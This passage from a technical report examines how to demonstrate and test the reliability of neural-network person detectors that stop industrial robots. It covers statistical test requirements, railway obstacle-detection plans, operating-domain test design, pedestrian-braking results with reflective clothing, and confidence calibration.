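Combining more frames reduces only the second term, so P never falls below q. The table uses the measured rate of 0.2518 for p.

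| Share missed in every frame (q) | Missed with 9 frames, per million encounters | Missed with 90 frames, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,004 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,004 | 10,000 |

Testers cannot work out q from the miss rate per frame. The measured rate of 0.2518 could come from a network that misses a random quarter of all frames, or from one that never recognises a quarter of the people and always recognises the rest. Over nine frames, the first network would miss about four encounters in a million, while the second would still miss one in four. To find out which kind they have, testers must count whole encounters. Showing that q is below one in a million takes 3 million encounters without a complete miss, which is the test that using nine frames was meant to avoid.

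Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, with misses that last for a while and then end. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependence between consecutive tests with two unknown quantities: the probability X that a test fails, and the probability Λ that the next test fails when the last one did. If each test result depends only on the one before, a run of n misses has probability X × Λⁿ⁻¹. For the Fraunhofer network, X is 0.2518. If nine out of ten misses were followed by another miss, the system would overlook about 11% of encounters even with nine frames. An assessor using this method states how confident they are that the tests are positively or negatively dependent, rather than simply assuming independence, and the calculation includes this confidence.

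The calculation also applies the hourly limit to each encounter. At ten encounters an hour and one group of nine frames per encounter, the rate would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about four times the limit. Increasing the group from nine to 11 independent frames would be enough to correct this.

Time is a harder constraint, because nine frames take about 0.9 seconds at ten frames per second and the example requirement for the cell allows only 0.3 seconds, or three frames. Even if those three frames were independent, the detector would miss 1.6% of encounters. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures nine frames in 0.3 seconds, but frames taken so close together are even more alike. False stops are also more likely under this rule than under one that requires several positive frames, because a single false detection stops the arm.

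### Using the operational profile

Testers can make better use of a limited number of encounters if they know how often each kind of situation occurs. They test each situation separately, weight its miss rate by the situation's share of real use, and add up the weighted rates. The table shows this calculation for one detector in two halls.

| Situation | Miss rate | Share in hall 1 | Share in hall 2 |
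|---|---|---|---|
| Worker upright | 1 in 10,000 | 94.5% | 90% |
| Worker carrying a box | 1 in 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Worker crouching | 1 in 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.12%** | **1.0%** |

In hall 1, testers would have to watch about 200,000 ordinary encounters to see 1,000 crouching workers. It is much easier to stage 1,000 crouching encounters and then weight the results by how often such encounters actually occur. The testers can recalculate the overall rate for another hall without repeating the tests, provided the detector performs the same way there.

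Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea at a much finer scale. They estimate the probability that a network misclassifies a random input, where "random" means drawn according to the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into small cells in which the correct answer should not change. For each cell they estimate how often it occurs in use and what share of its inputs the network gets wrong. The weighted sum gives the overall probability:

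*P(misclassification) = Σ (share of use in the cell) × (share of the cell's inputs misclassified)*

The cells address a weakness of ordinary test sets. A network may classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy with barely visible changes, so success on one image is limited evidence about similar images. Other methods check only whether any misclassified input exists near a test image. Dong and colleagues measure the proportion of nearby inputs that are misclassified, because every practical application accepts some risk and robustness to all changes is rarely achievable. They tried the approach on benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

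Errors in the estimated profile carry over into the method's result. If workers in hall 1 crouch twice as often as the testers believed, the overall miss rate almost doubles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines the quality of the data used for such assessments. A camera image also consists of millions of values, so testers cannot test every cell and have to sample and extrapolate. The result is a probability per image, which does not address consecutive misses in a single encounter.

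Weighting doesn't avoid the rule of three either. Suppose the overall limit is one miss in 10 million encounters, and 5% of encounters are with crouching workers. Even if all the allowed misses were of crouching workers, the detector could miss at most one in 500,000 of these workers. Showing this takes 1.5 million encounters with crouching workers without a miss.

### A test plan for trains without drivers

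Railway researchers have published a more detailed test plan than any available for factories. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, study unstaffed freight trains running on ordinary tracks at up to 120 km/h. The detection system may overlook an obstacle at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the figure for SIL 3. They assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice in 24 hours and that a single detection channel fails in 4% of these cases. One channel alone would therefore fail about 0.0033 times per hour, about 33,000 times the permitted rate.

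Combining six channels, arranged as three pairs, brings the rate below the limit. If the channels fail independently, the probabilities multiply to 0.04⁶, and the rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The tests then only have to show a miss rate of 4% for each network, which a few hundred thousand images can confirm, rather than one in millions for a single network.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe two ways to estimate a network's error rate. In the simpler one, testers show the network random images with known contents and count the errors. For a miss rate near 4%, a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points and a confidence of 99.9%, they need 367,702 images. Peleska and colleagues do not fully trust this result. A network does not classify images the way people do, so images that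 look different to the testers may be nearly the same test for the network, and testers cannot be sure that the sample exercised all the relevant parts of it.

In the second method, the testers analyse the network's internal calculations and sort images into classes that the network treats alike. Some classes contain only correctly detected obstacles, while others contain only misses. The testers then draw random images until they have hit every known class at least once. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets until they own every card in a series. The expected number of draws is:

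*E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx*

Here pᵢ is the probability that a random image belongs to class i, and the product runs over all classes.

Peleska and colleagues work through an example with ten types of obstacle, at most two of them on the track at once. They assume 165 classes of misses, 165 classes of false alarms, and one group each for images the network correctly judges to be clear or blocked. On average, testers need 52,617 images to get at least one from every class and group. In simulations, 90,000 were always enough. If testers use five batches of 90,000 images (450,000 in total) and estimate a miss rate of 2%, they can be 99.9% confident that the true rate is below about 2.1%.

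The second method also gives a limit on how common an undiscovered class could be. Peleska and colleagues added an imaginary class to the simulation and reduced its probability until one of the five batches missed it, at about one image in 100,000. They conclude that an undiscovered class must be at least that rare. The rule of three gives a similar upper limit of about 7 in a million if no new class appears in 450,000 images.

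They consider such a class negligible, which is reasonable for a single network with a permitted miss rate of 4% but may not be for the six channels together. Suppose all six miss the same rare kind of obstacle, which accounts for one case in 100,000. With two cases every 24 hours, the system would miss it about 8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, eight times the permitted rate. Multiplying the six miss rates would not reveal this.

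All the numbers in the example are fictitious, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed at the time. Peleska and colleagues tried their analysis of the network's internal classes only on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They also use the error rate per image as the error rate per obstacle, as if each obstacle produced one image. The plan shows convincingly that each network needs only a manageable amount of testing, but the safety of the train depends on the channels being independent.

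### What testing alone cannot prove

The arithmetic behind the 340 years applies to software in general, not only AI, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft controls may have a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and showing that they meet it would take about 340,000 years of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several independently written programs as a remedy, because engineers would have to show that the programs rarely fail together, which takes just as much testing.

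In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure can give it only about a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. A year without a miss is therefore fair evidence about a detector's reliability over the following weeks, but poor evidence about its reliability over the following century.

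Both papers leave open the possibility that an assessor has other knowledge, which Bayesian statistics can take into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how probable different miss rates are before the test, and updates it with the results. Assessors may choose a prior because it simplifies the mathematics, and so introduce optimistic assumptions without noticing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this risk. Assessors state only what they can justify, and the method uses the least favourable prior that agrees with their statement.

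In the simplest case, the assessor has a confidence θ that the miss rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit p. The least favourable prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least:

*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

The table shows how many encounters are then needed for level d at ten encounters an hour, where p is one in 10 million. The goal ε is ten times stricter than p, and the final confidence is 95%.

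| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Encounters without a miss | Time for one device |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 million | 373 years |
| 80% | 17.3 million | 198 years |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 95 years |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 24 years |

The method requires slightly more testing than the rule of three when prior evidence is weak, and much less when it is strong. At 94%, a few dozen cells could finish the test within a year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the driving required for autonomous vehicles to a feasible level.

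Most of the proof then comes from the prior. To start at 94%, an assessor must be almost certain, before seeing the detector at work, that it is ten times better than required. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that, for extreme requirements, the other evidence would have to support "very strong prior beliefs", and that the method gives enough confidence only when the requirements are less extreme.

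For conventional software, that confidence can come from a strict development process or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. A person detector has no complete specification, so such a proof is not possible. Dong and colleagues suggest that their estimates from operational profiles and robustness tests could supply the prior, but these estimates also come from a limited set of images. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* mentions another source, statistical models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers improve a system. Such a forecast may be useful for a detector that improves steadily, but it is less convincing when each retraining corrects some weaknesses and may create new ones.

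*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to a detector that moves to a new place. According to the paper, assessors often either accept all of the earlier evidence or discard it. The paper instead combines data from the new environment with a weighted share of the old data. For instance, a detector with 10 million encounters in one hall could start in a similar hall with credit for 2 million. This is more sensible than either extreme, but somebody has to justify the weight, and two halls that look alike to an engineer may differ in a detail that causes the network to make errors.

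### Do hourly limits apply to a network at all?

All these calculations judge a network's misses by limits that engineers designed for control system failures. Practice is divided on whether this is legitimate. Kurzidem and colleagues apply the limit for level b to their network, and the railway researchers apply the limit for SIL 3. But ISO 13849-1 sets no failure rate for software, and the railway standard EN 50129 allows engineers to count on redundancy only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore conclude that the existing railway standards are not enough for certification. They also use ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that lets them include errors from imperfect training.

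The main argument for using the limits is that a missed detection can harm a worker just as much as a hardware fault. If engineers leave out missed detections, they may certify a chain of cameras, computers and switches to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour while the network overlooks someone every week. In the railway analysis, Gleirscher and colleagues found that classification errors determine almost the entire failure probability, and that faults in the sensors and in the unit that compares the channels play no significant role.

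The argument against them is that a network's miss rate changes with the people and the lighting in each hall. A relay wears out at a similar rate in most factories, so engineers can look up its failure rate in a database. A network's average miss rate can also hide a group that the detector never recognises, whereas a worn relay would endanger everyone in the hall alike. For example, a network might miss every worker in a fire suit and nobody else. At ten encounters an hour, it would still meet the limit for level d if these workers accounted for one encounter in 10 million.

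A practical objection is also that developers are tempted to rely on assumptions to reach a figure that nobody can verify directly, as the nine-frame calculation shows. Kurzidem and colleagues themselves consider it infeasible to rely only on measured performance, because there are too few test samples. They want additional evidence about properties such as robustness to noise.

The objections are stronger against the way engineers demonstrate an hourly figure than against the figure itself. As an upper limit on the average, the figure lets engineers compare the network's misses with the other risks in the chain. They must report it with the operational profile for which it holds and a separate limit for each group of people the detector might overlook. Failure-rate databases and automatic credit for redundancy are useless for a network because both rely on faults occurring at random.

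## How is the detector tested under real operating conditions?

A miss rate holds only for the conditions in which testers measured it. Testers therefore start from a written description of the conditions in which the detector has to work, and try to test across them systematically. They also look for conditions missing from the description that make the detector fail.

### Turning the operating domain into a test plan

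Kurzidem and colleagues describe their operational design domain (ODD) in entries that all have the same five fields. This is the entry for human movement:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; arms and legs 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumption | The limits apply to all personnel covered by the safety function |

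The team borrowed the structure from PAS 1883, a British specification for automated vehicles, and used existing standards on body measurements and collaborative robots as a guide to anatomy and speed. The assumptions matter as much as the limits. For example, the team assumes that other measures deal with vibration. If a passing crane shakes the ceiling cameras, that assumption is wrong and the tests don't cover the effect on the detector.

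Each limit affects the images the detector receives. At ten frames per second, a worker walking at 1,600 millimetres per second moves 160 millimetres between frames. If the camera exposes each frame for a hundredth of a second, a hand at full speed travels 20 millimetres during the exposure, enough to blur the fingers. Under the acceleration limit, someone standing behind a rack can reach full walking speed in 0.8 seconds. Testers can turn this entry into four cases: a worker who stands still, one who walks slowly, one who walks at the limit, and one who starts suddenly from behind an obstacle. They can add a fifth case slightly above the limit to check whether detection gets gradually worse outside the domain or fails abruptly.

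The number of cases grows quickly when testers combine attributes. Suppose the domain distinguishes eight positions around the arm, five postures, five kinds of clothing, four light levels, three kinds of load and three speeds. That makes 7,200 combinations, and staging each one ten times would take 72,000 encounters. Software testers often shorten such lists with pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from different attributes occurs together in at least one test. Here that takes at least 40 tests, the product of the two longest lists (8 × 5). Covering every combination of three values takes at least 200.

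Forty tests would include a crouching worker in every position and a fire suit at every light level, but might not include a crouching worker in a fire suit in dim light. A reasonable compromise is to cover every pair of attribute values and then test every combination of the few attributes known to cause problems.

Conditions that happen to coincide can also mislead testers. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of data in which all the good examples come from daytime and all the bad ones from night. Similarly, a tester who films fire suits only during the night shift cannot tell whether the suits or the darkness caused the misses.

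Testing all 7,200 combinations covers only the listed factors, so it won't show how welding smoke affects the detector if nobody listed it. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore treat the ODD as provisional and add a factor when the network turns out to be sensitive to it.

### A library of triggering conditions

Kurzidem and colleagues recommend keeping a "library of potential triggering conditions" to track known weaknesses. Developers start it with what experts already know, add to it during testing and reuse it in other projects. An entry on people tying their shoes, for instance, could record the suspected cause (few bent poses in the training images), the test (eight directions, three distances, ten seconds in each pose), the result and the remedy.

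The three groups of failures from the Fraunhofer laboratory (hidden bodies, unusual poses and unexpected clothing) would be good first entries. The team reports only the total number of misses, but a count for each group would be more useful to a tester because the remedies differ.

An object can hide a worker from one camera but not from another. Someone carrying a box should therefore approach the arm from every side while all three cameras record, and testers should check that at least one camera detects the person at every moment. Separate totals of each camera's misses would not show whether all three missed the person at the same time.

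The team's motion detector is a backup for unusual poses, so the critical test is a worker who crouches and keeps still, whom both the network and the motion detector may miss. To test the effect of clothing, testers can collect the clothes that people in the hall actually wear, including visitors, cleaners and the fire brigade.

### What each kind of test can show

Testing on recorded images takes the least effort, because testers label the people in them once and can then run every new version of the network on exactly the same scenes. But recordings cannot show whether the arm would have stopped in time, and they contain only what happened while the cameras were running.

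Testers can create more test cases from existing recordings by degrading the images. They take frames in which the detector finds the worker, then add blur, noise or darkness in steps until it no longer does. Because the detector found the worker in the original frame, they know the change caused the miss. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on AI in machine safety for a German accident insurers' journal, lists image errors, fluctuating brightness and contrast, and dirt as examples of what such systems must tolerate. A detector that first fails at half the normal brightness has much more margin than one that fails at 90%. However, the changes are often too simple. For example, darkening the whole image evenly does not reproduce the effect of a broken lamp that leaves one corner of the cell in shadow.

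Simulation lets testers create scenes that would be too dangerous or too rare to stage, such as a worker falling towards a moving arm, but it needs more checking against reality than any other method. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated an automated car approaching a pedestrian and repeated selected cases on a test track. Of these, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

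The second figure matters more for safety, because about one in 15 simulated passes was wrong. That accuracy is good for choosing which cases to try on a track, but far too low to confirm a limit of one miss in 4 million encounters. The comparison covers the whole car, so some of the gap between simulation and track may come from braking or timing instead of detection. Developers of a factory detector could measure their own gap by staging a few hundred encounters in the hall, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing the misses one by one.

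Tests with dummies on a track or in the real cell test the entire chain from camera to brake. They are slow, so testers usually manage only a few runs per condition. The result also depends on how closely the dummy resembles a person.

In a supervised field trial, the detector runs in the actual workplace while a fence or light barrier still protects the workers. This is the best way to discover conditions that nobody listed, but it mainly finds the common ones. At ten encounters an hour, a situation that arises once in 10,000 encounters will occur on average once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks of non-stop operation.

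Beckers considers it impossible to test every relevant scenario. So in practice, testers use the cheap methods to find suspicious conditions and the expensive ones to check them.

### Reflective clothing at night

Road tests provide some of the clearest measurements of how clothing and lighting affect detection. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the left or right. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Street lighting was off, at 10 lux, or at the 20 lux that the US government recommends for crosswalks.

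The researchers tested all 24 combinations of direction, clothing and lighting with low beams, and two more with high beams. They ran each combination up to three times, stopping early if a car clearly failed or succeeded. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the figures for low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

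| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
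| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on only a few runs, so small differences mean little. The CR-V's better result at 10 lux than at 20 when the dummy wore white could be chance. The zeros for the jacket and the strips are much stronger evidence, because the CR-V never slowed in any of those 12 combinations of clothing, lighting and direction.

The table also shows why testers need to change conditions in combination. Starting from black clothes on an unlit road, changing only the clothes to white had no effect on the CR-V's speed, and adding 10 lux of light alone reduced it by 9%. Making both changes reduced it by 95%. A tester who varied one factor at a time would have concluded that neither helped much.

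Strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person, but they seem to have made it harder for two of the cars to do so. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the systems treated the strips as separate segments instead of a complete human shape, but they did not establish the cause. Kidd nevertheless told Streetsblog (*Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people*, 2025) that governments should continue to recommend reflective clothing.

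IIHS gave the CR-V its "advanced" rating in earlier night tests, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, so nobody would have learned of the problem from the rating. Kidd and Spivey worry that the strict specifications for test dummies may encourage manufacturers to develop systems that recognise the dummy better than they recognise people, and they suggest varying its clothes. Earlier IIHS research found a similar contrast on public roads, where automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness.

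### Would real safety clothing do better?

The strips in the IIHS tests were on black cloth, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent yellow or orange. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested a complete outfit of this kind with four newer cars in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). An adult dummy crossed at walking pace in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, with five runs per condition.

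| Car | Collisions avoided by day: ordinary / high-visibility clothing | Collisions avoided at night: ordinary / high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 / 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 / 5 of 5 |

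High-visibility clothing is therefore not a problem for every system, and the Malibu may even have done better with it. The Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five night runs with the outfit, although it had handled the same outfit perfectly by day. It also failed to respond in two of five night runs with ordinary clothes, so these runs alone are too few to separate the effect of the clothing from that of the darkness. Another Honda failed completely in the IIHS tests, which makes an effect of the clothing more plausible.

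Five runs can reveal a major weakness, but they are too few to demonstrate reliability. A car that collides in 45% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing all five without a collision.

Track tests can also make a detector look worse than it is if testers count only collisions. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3 warned the driver in all five runs but never applied the brakes by itself. The test drivers released the accelerator after each warning, and the car's regenerative braking, which slows it by recovering energy, prevented three collisions. In the other two runs the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. Counting only collisions would give two failures of "pedestrian detection", although the car detected the pedestrian every time. Testers who want to improve a network need to record its output as well as what the machine did.

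AAA also repeated a night test from 2019 with newer versions of the same four models. The older cars avoided none of 16 collisions and the newer ones avoided 12 of 20, which shows how quickly test results for detectors can go out of date.

### People who differ from the standard dummy

Vehicles can also be worse at avoiding some people than others. The newest IIHS tests, of cargo vans and heavy pickups, include a child dummy. According to IIHS (2026), several vehicles were worse at avoiding the child in daylight than an adult at night. In some runs, the system detected the child at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS suspects the cause is a combination of the dummy's height, the tall front ends and sensors mounted up near the rear-view mirror.

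A factory camera can have a similar blind spot close to the base of the robot arm. A test would miss this if it ended as soon as the detector reported a worker, so the worker needs to walk all the way to the arm and stay there for a while.

The networks themselves also miss some groups of people more often than others. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 24 leading detection methods on the same photographs, and all 24 missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. At night, detection also differed significantly between men and women.

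Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled pedestrians in street images by skin tone. The detectors they tested performed better on people with lighter skin, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

These detectors came from research, and a commercial product may behave differently. The results also do not transfer directly to a factory, where children are outside the domain and helmets and gloves cover much of the skin. They are still a good reason not to recruit all test subjects from one engineering office. Testers should recruit people who differ in height, build and skin tone, and report the misses for each group.

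### Cameras on forklifts and construction machines

Detecting people is harder with cameras on mobile machines than with the ceiling cameras in the factory cell, because the background changes as the machine moves. INRS (2024), the French research institute for occupational safety, concluded that no one could yet guarantee a reliability level for devices that detect people near such machines with existing technology. It does not regard collision warning or avoidance systems using these devices as protective measures, and the driver remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

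INRS wants manufacturers to state in the instructions which cases a device misses, what its limits are, which tests to carry out and how to maintain it. In one of its examples, a laser scanner, which is a conventional technology, may fail to detect a person dressed in black. Weaknesses related to clothing are therefore not unique to neural networks, although they are easier to explain and test in a scanner because dark cloth reflects less of the laser light.

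The institute recommends that companies shortlist several models and, where possible, try them under real working conditions before choosing one. After installation, the installer should adjust and test the device together with the user, and specify checks for later operation.

INRS also says that a device should detect pedestrians in any position, including crouching. *Kamerabasierte Personenerkennungssysteme* (2025), a German document on safety subsidies for construction machinery, describes suitable camera systems as already detecting people in real time and in every posture.

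Buyers have good reason to check that description with their own staff, because the Fraunhofer network failed to detect crouching workers. They can build on the performance tests in ISO 16001 for object detection systems on earth-moving machines (ISO, 2017).

### What 97% accuracy leaves open

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson built their face recognition system with RISE, a Swedish research institute, and reached an average accuracy of about 97.5% over five training runs. The system worked consistently, but in a very narrow domain. The data were 1,800 indoor webcam images: 650 of each author, 200 of a third person and 300 labelled "unknown", such as images of background, objects and noise.

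They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation during development and 10% for the final test. No image appeared in more than one part, but all came from the same collection, so a test image could closely resemble a training image of the same person in the same room. The two students acknowledge that the network may have memorised such similarities and that, without an independent data set, the measured accuracy is probably too high.

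The result also depended on how the developers prepared the images. Accuracy stayed near 97% when they removed the colour or cropped the images to the face, but fell to about 86% when they did both. If the developers' own image preparation can reduce accuracy by about 11 percentage points, an unfamiliar hall could reduce it by at least as much.

The overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often the gate opens to a stranger, which is the dangerous error. The students wanted this to happen in at most 1% of cases. A tenth of the "unknown" images is only about 30, and even a perfect score on 30 images is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. The students also note that the data did not represent the variety of real strangers, such as visitors, children and contractors.

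Finally, the system recognises particular authorised people, whereas the factory cell needs a detector that finds any person at all. Failing to detect a person in the cell is dangerous because the arm keeps moving, whereas someone the network does not recognise at the gate should stay locked out, which is safe.

Detection and identification are easy to confuse in German because *Personenerkennung* can mean either. The industry network behind a guide from VBG (2026), a German accident insurer, switched to *Personendetektion* this year to make clear that its systems do not identify anyone.

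### After release

A detector that passes every test can still become less reliable as the workplace changes. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore add an outer loop to their development cycle, in which developers keep monitoring the system in use and feed what they learn back into development.

Some changes look like improvements, such as new overalls with reflective strips that help forklift drivers see workers. Given the IIHS results, a tester would want to try these overalls with the detector first. But the person who orders work clothes probably does not know that the robot arm depends on a camera, so the factory needs a rule about which changes to report and to whom.

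Dust also builds up on the camera lens over time and reduces contrast, and a knock can turn the camera by a few degrees. The system can check for some of these changes automatically by comparing the sharpness and position of fixed floor marks with reference images. A worker can also walk a marked route at the start of each shift to confirm that the arm stops. This walk reveals a blind or displaced camera, but not whether the detector has become slightly worse at detecting crouching workers.

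Monitoring the number of stops is another simple check, provided that somebody investigates both increases and decreases. An increase may mean more false alarms, while a decrease, though welcome in production, could mean that the detector has begun to overlook people. A light barrier or a review of recordings can show whether either is happening.

Software updates need particular care because a new version can miss fewer people overall but miss some that the old version detected. Suppose the old network misses 60 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses only 40. The new network may have corrected 45 of the old misses and introduced 25 others. If those 25 all involve workers carrying a certain kind of crate, the update has created a new danger. Testers should compare the two versions encounter by encounter and look for a pattern in the new misses.

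How much to retest depends on what changed. The table gives a reasonable minimum for the factory cell.

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New lamps or windows | Glare, deep shadows | Staged encounters at the affected positions and times of day |
| New work clothes | Workers look unfamiliar to the network | Each garment in every posture and light level |
| Rack or machine moved | New hiding places, different background | Approaches from every side with all cameras recording |
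| Camera replaced or remounted | Different colours, angle or delay | Reference scenes, coverage and response time |
| Faster arm | The worker must be detected farther away | New separation distance and encounters at that distance |
| Retrained network | New misses anywhere in the domain | The complete final test, including the library of triggering conditions |

Retraining the network requires the most retesting because nobody can tell from the changed parameters which situations the training has affected. Swapping a lamp doesn't change the network, so the testers can keep their results for the parts of the hall where the light stays the same.

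## Can the detector tell when it is uncertain?

Workers are safer if the system can recognise a doubtful result and slow or stop the arm. Developers can estimate uncertainty in several ways while the machine is running. Recent monitors catch some misses but raise far more false warnings than a factory could accept.

### Unclear images and missing knowledge

Some uncertainty comes from the image. If a rack hides all but a worker's elbow and the light is poor, even an attentive person may be unable to tell whether anyone is there. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. More training does not reduce it, although a better lamp or another camera can. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. A worker in a fire suit may be in full view, but a network trained without images of such suits has little basis for its output. Adding those images and retraining can reduce this uncertainty.

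Bensalem and colleagues express the distinction as a sum:

*error rate = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error*

The estimation error is the gap in error rate between the trained network and the best possible network of the same design. The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best classifier of any kind. Both are epistemic, because better training or a better design would reduce them. The Bayes error is aleatoric. It is the rate at which even the best classifier would be wrong on these images. Testers cannot measure these three errors separately on a real detector, but the distinction helps them choose a remedy, such as new lamps for a dark corner or new training images for an unfamiliar suit.

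The tester's uncertainty about the miss rate is separate from the detector's own uncertainty. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Another 10,000 encounters would narrow the range of plausible rates without changing the network. A tester may also know precisely that a detector misses one crouching worker in five, even though its output indicates no uncertainty about any of them.

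### Calibration

A detector's confidence scores, one for each box it draws around a possible person, are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a person. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes with only two different scores:

| Score | Boxes | Boxes with a person | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 480 | 80% |
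| 0.05 | 400 | 80 | 20% |

This detector is overconfident in both directions, with an average gap of 15 percentage points between score and actual frequency. The low scores are the dangerous ones because, if the arm stops only for scores above 0.5, the system ignores 80 real people instead of the 20 expected from the scores.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a person, 0 otherwise). Lower values are better. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, split it into three parts:

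*Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability*

For the example, this gives 0.2464 − 0.0864 + 0.0225 = 0.1825. The variance depends only on how often boxes contain a person. The resolution measures how well the scores separate people from other objects, and the unreliability is the calibration error. If developers replaced scores of 0.95 with 0.80 and scores of 0.05 with 0.20, the unreliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.16.

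With calibrated scores, designers can set the threshold according to the consequences of each error. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Taylor, Picón and Dhakal let the user choose λ, the number of false alarms that are acceptable to avoid one miss. Discarding a box that contains a person with probability p costs λ × p on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p. The system should therefore keep the box if

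*p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)*

With λ = 9, the limit is 0.1. The overconfident detector would discard the 400 boxes it scored at 0.05, although their true probability is 0.20, twice the limit.

### Ensembles and out-of-distribution monitors

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks for the same task, starting each from different random values or giving each a different selection of images. In use, all the networks process every frame. If four detect a worker and the fifth does not, the disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer, and the system can treat it as a warning.

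An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computing as one network, and agreement among the five is weak evidence that they are right if they share a weakness, such as too few training images of crouching workers. Gerber and colleagues point out that the uncertainty estimates of ensembles generally come without statistical guarantees. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which the ranges from an ensemble contained an object's true position 21% of the time, against a target of 90%.

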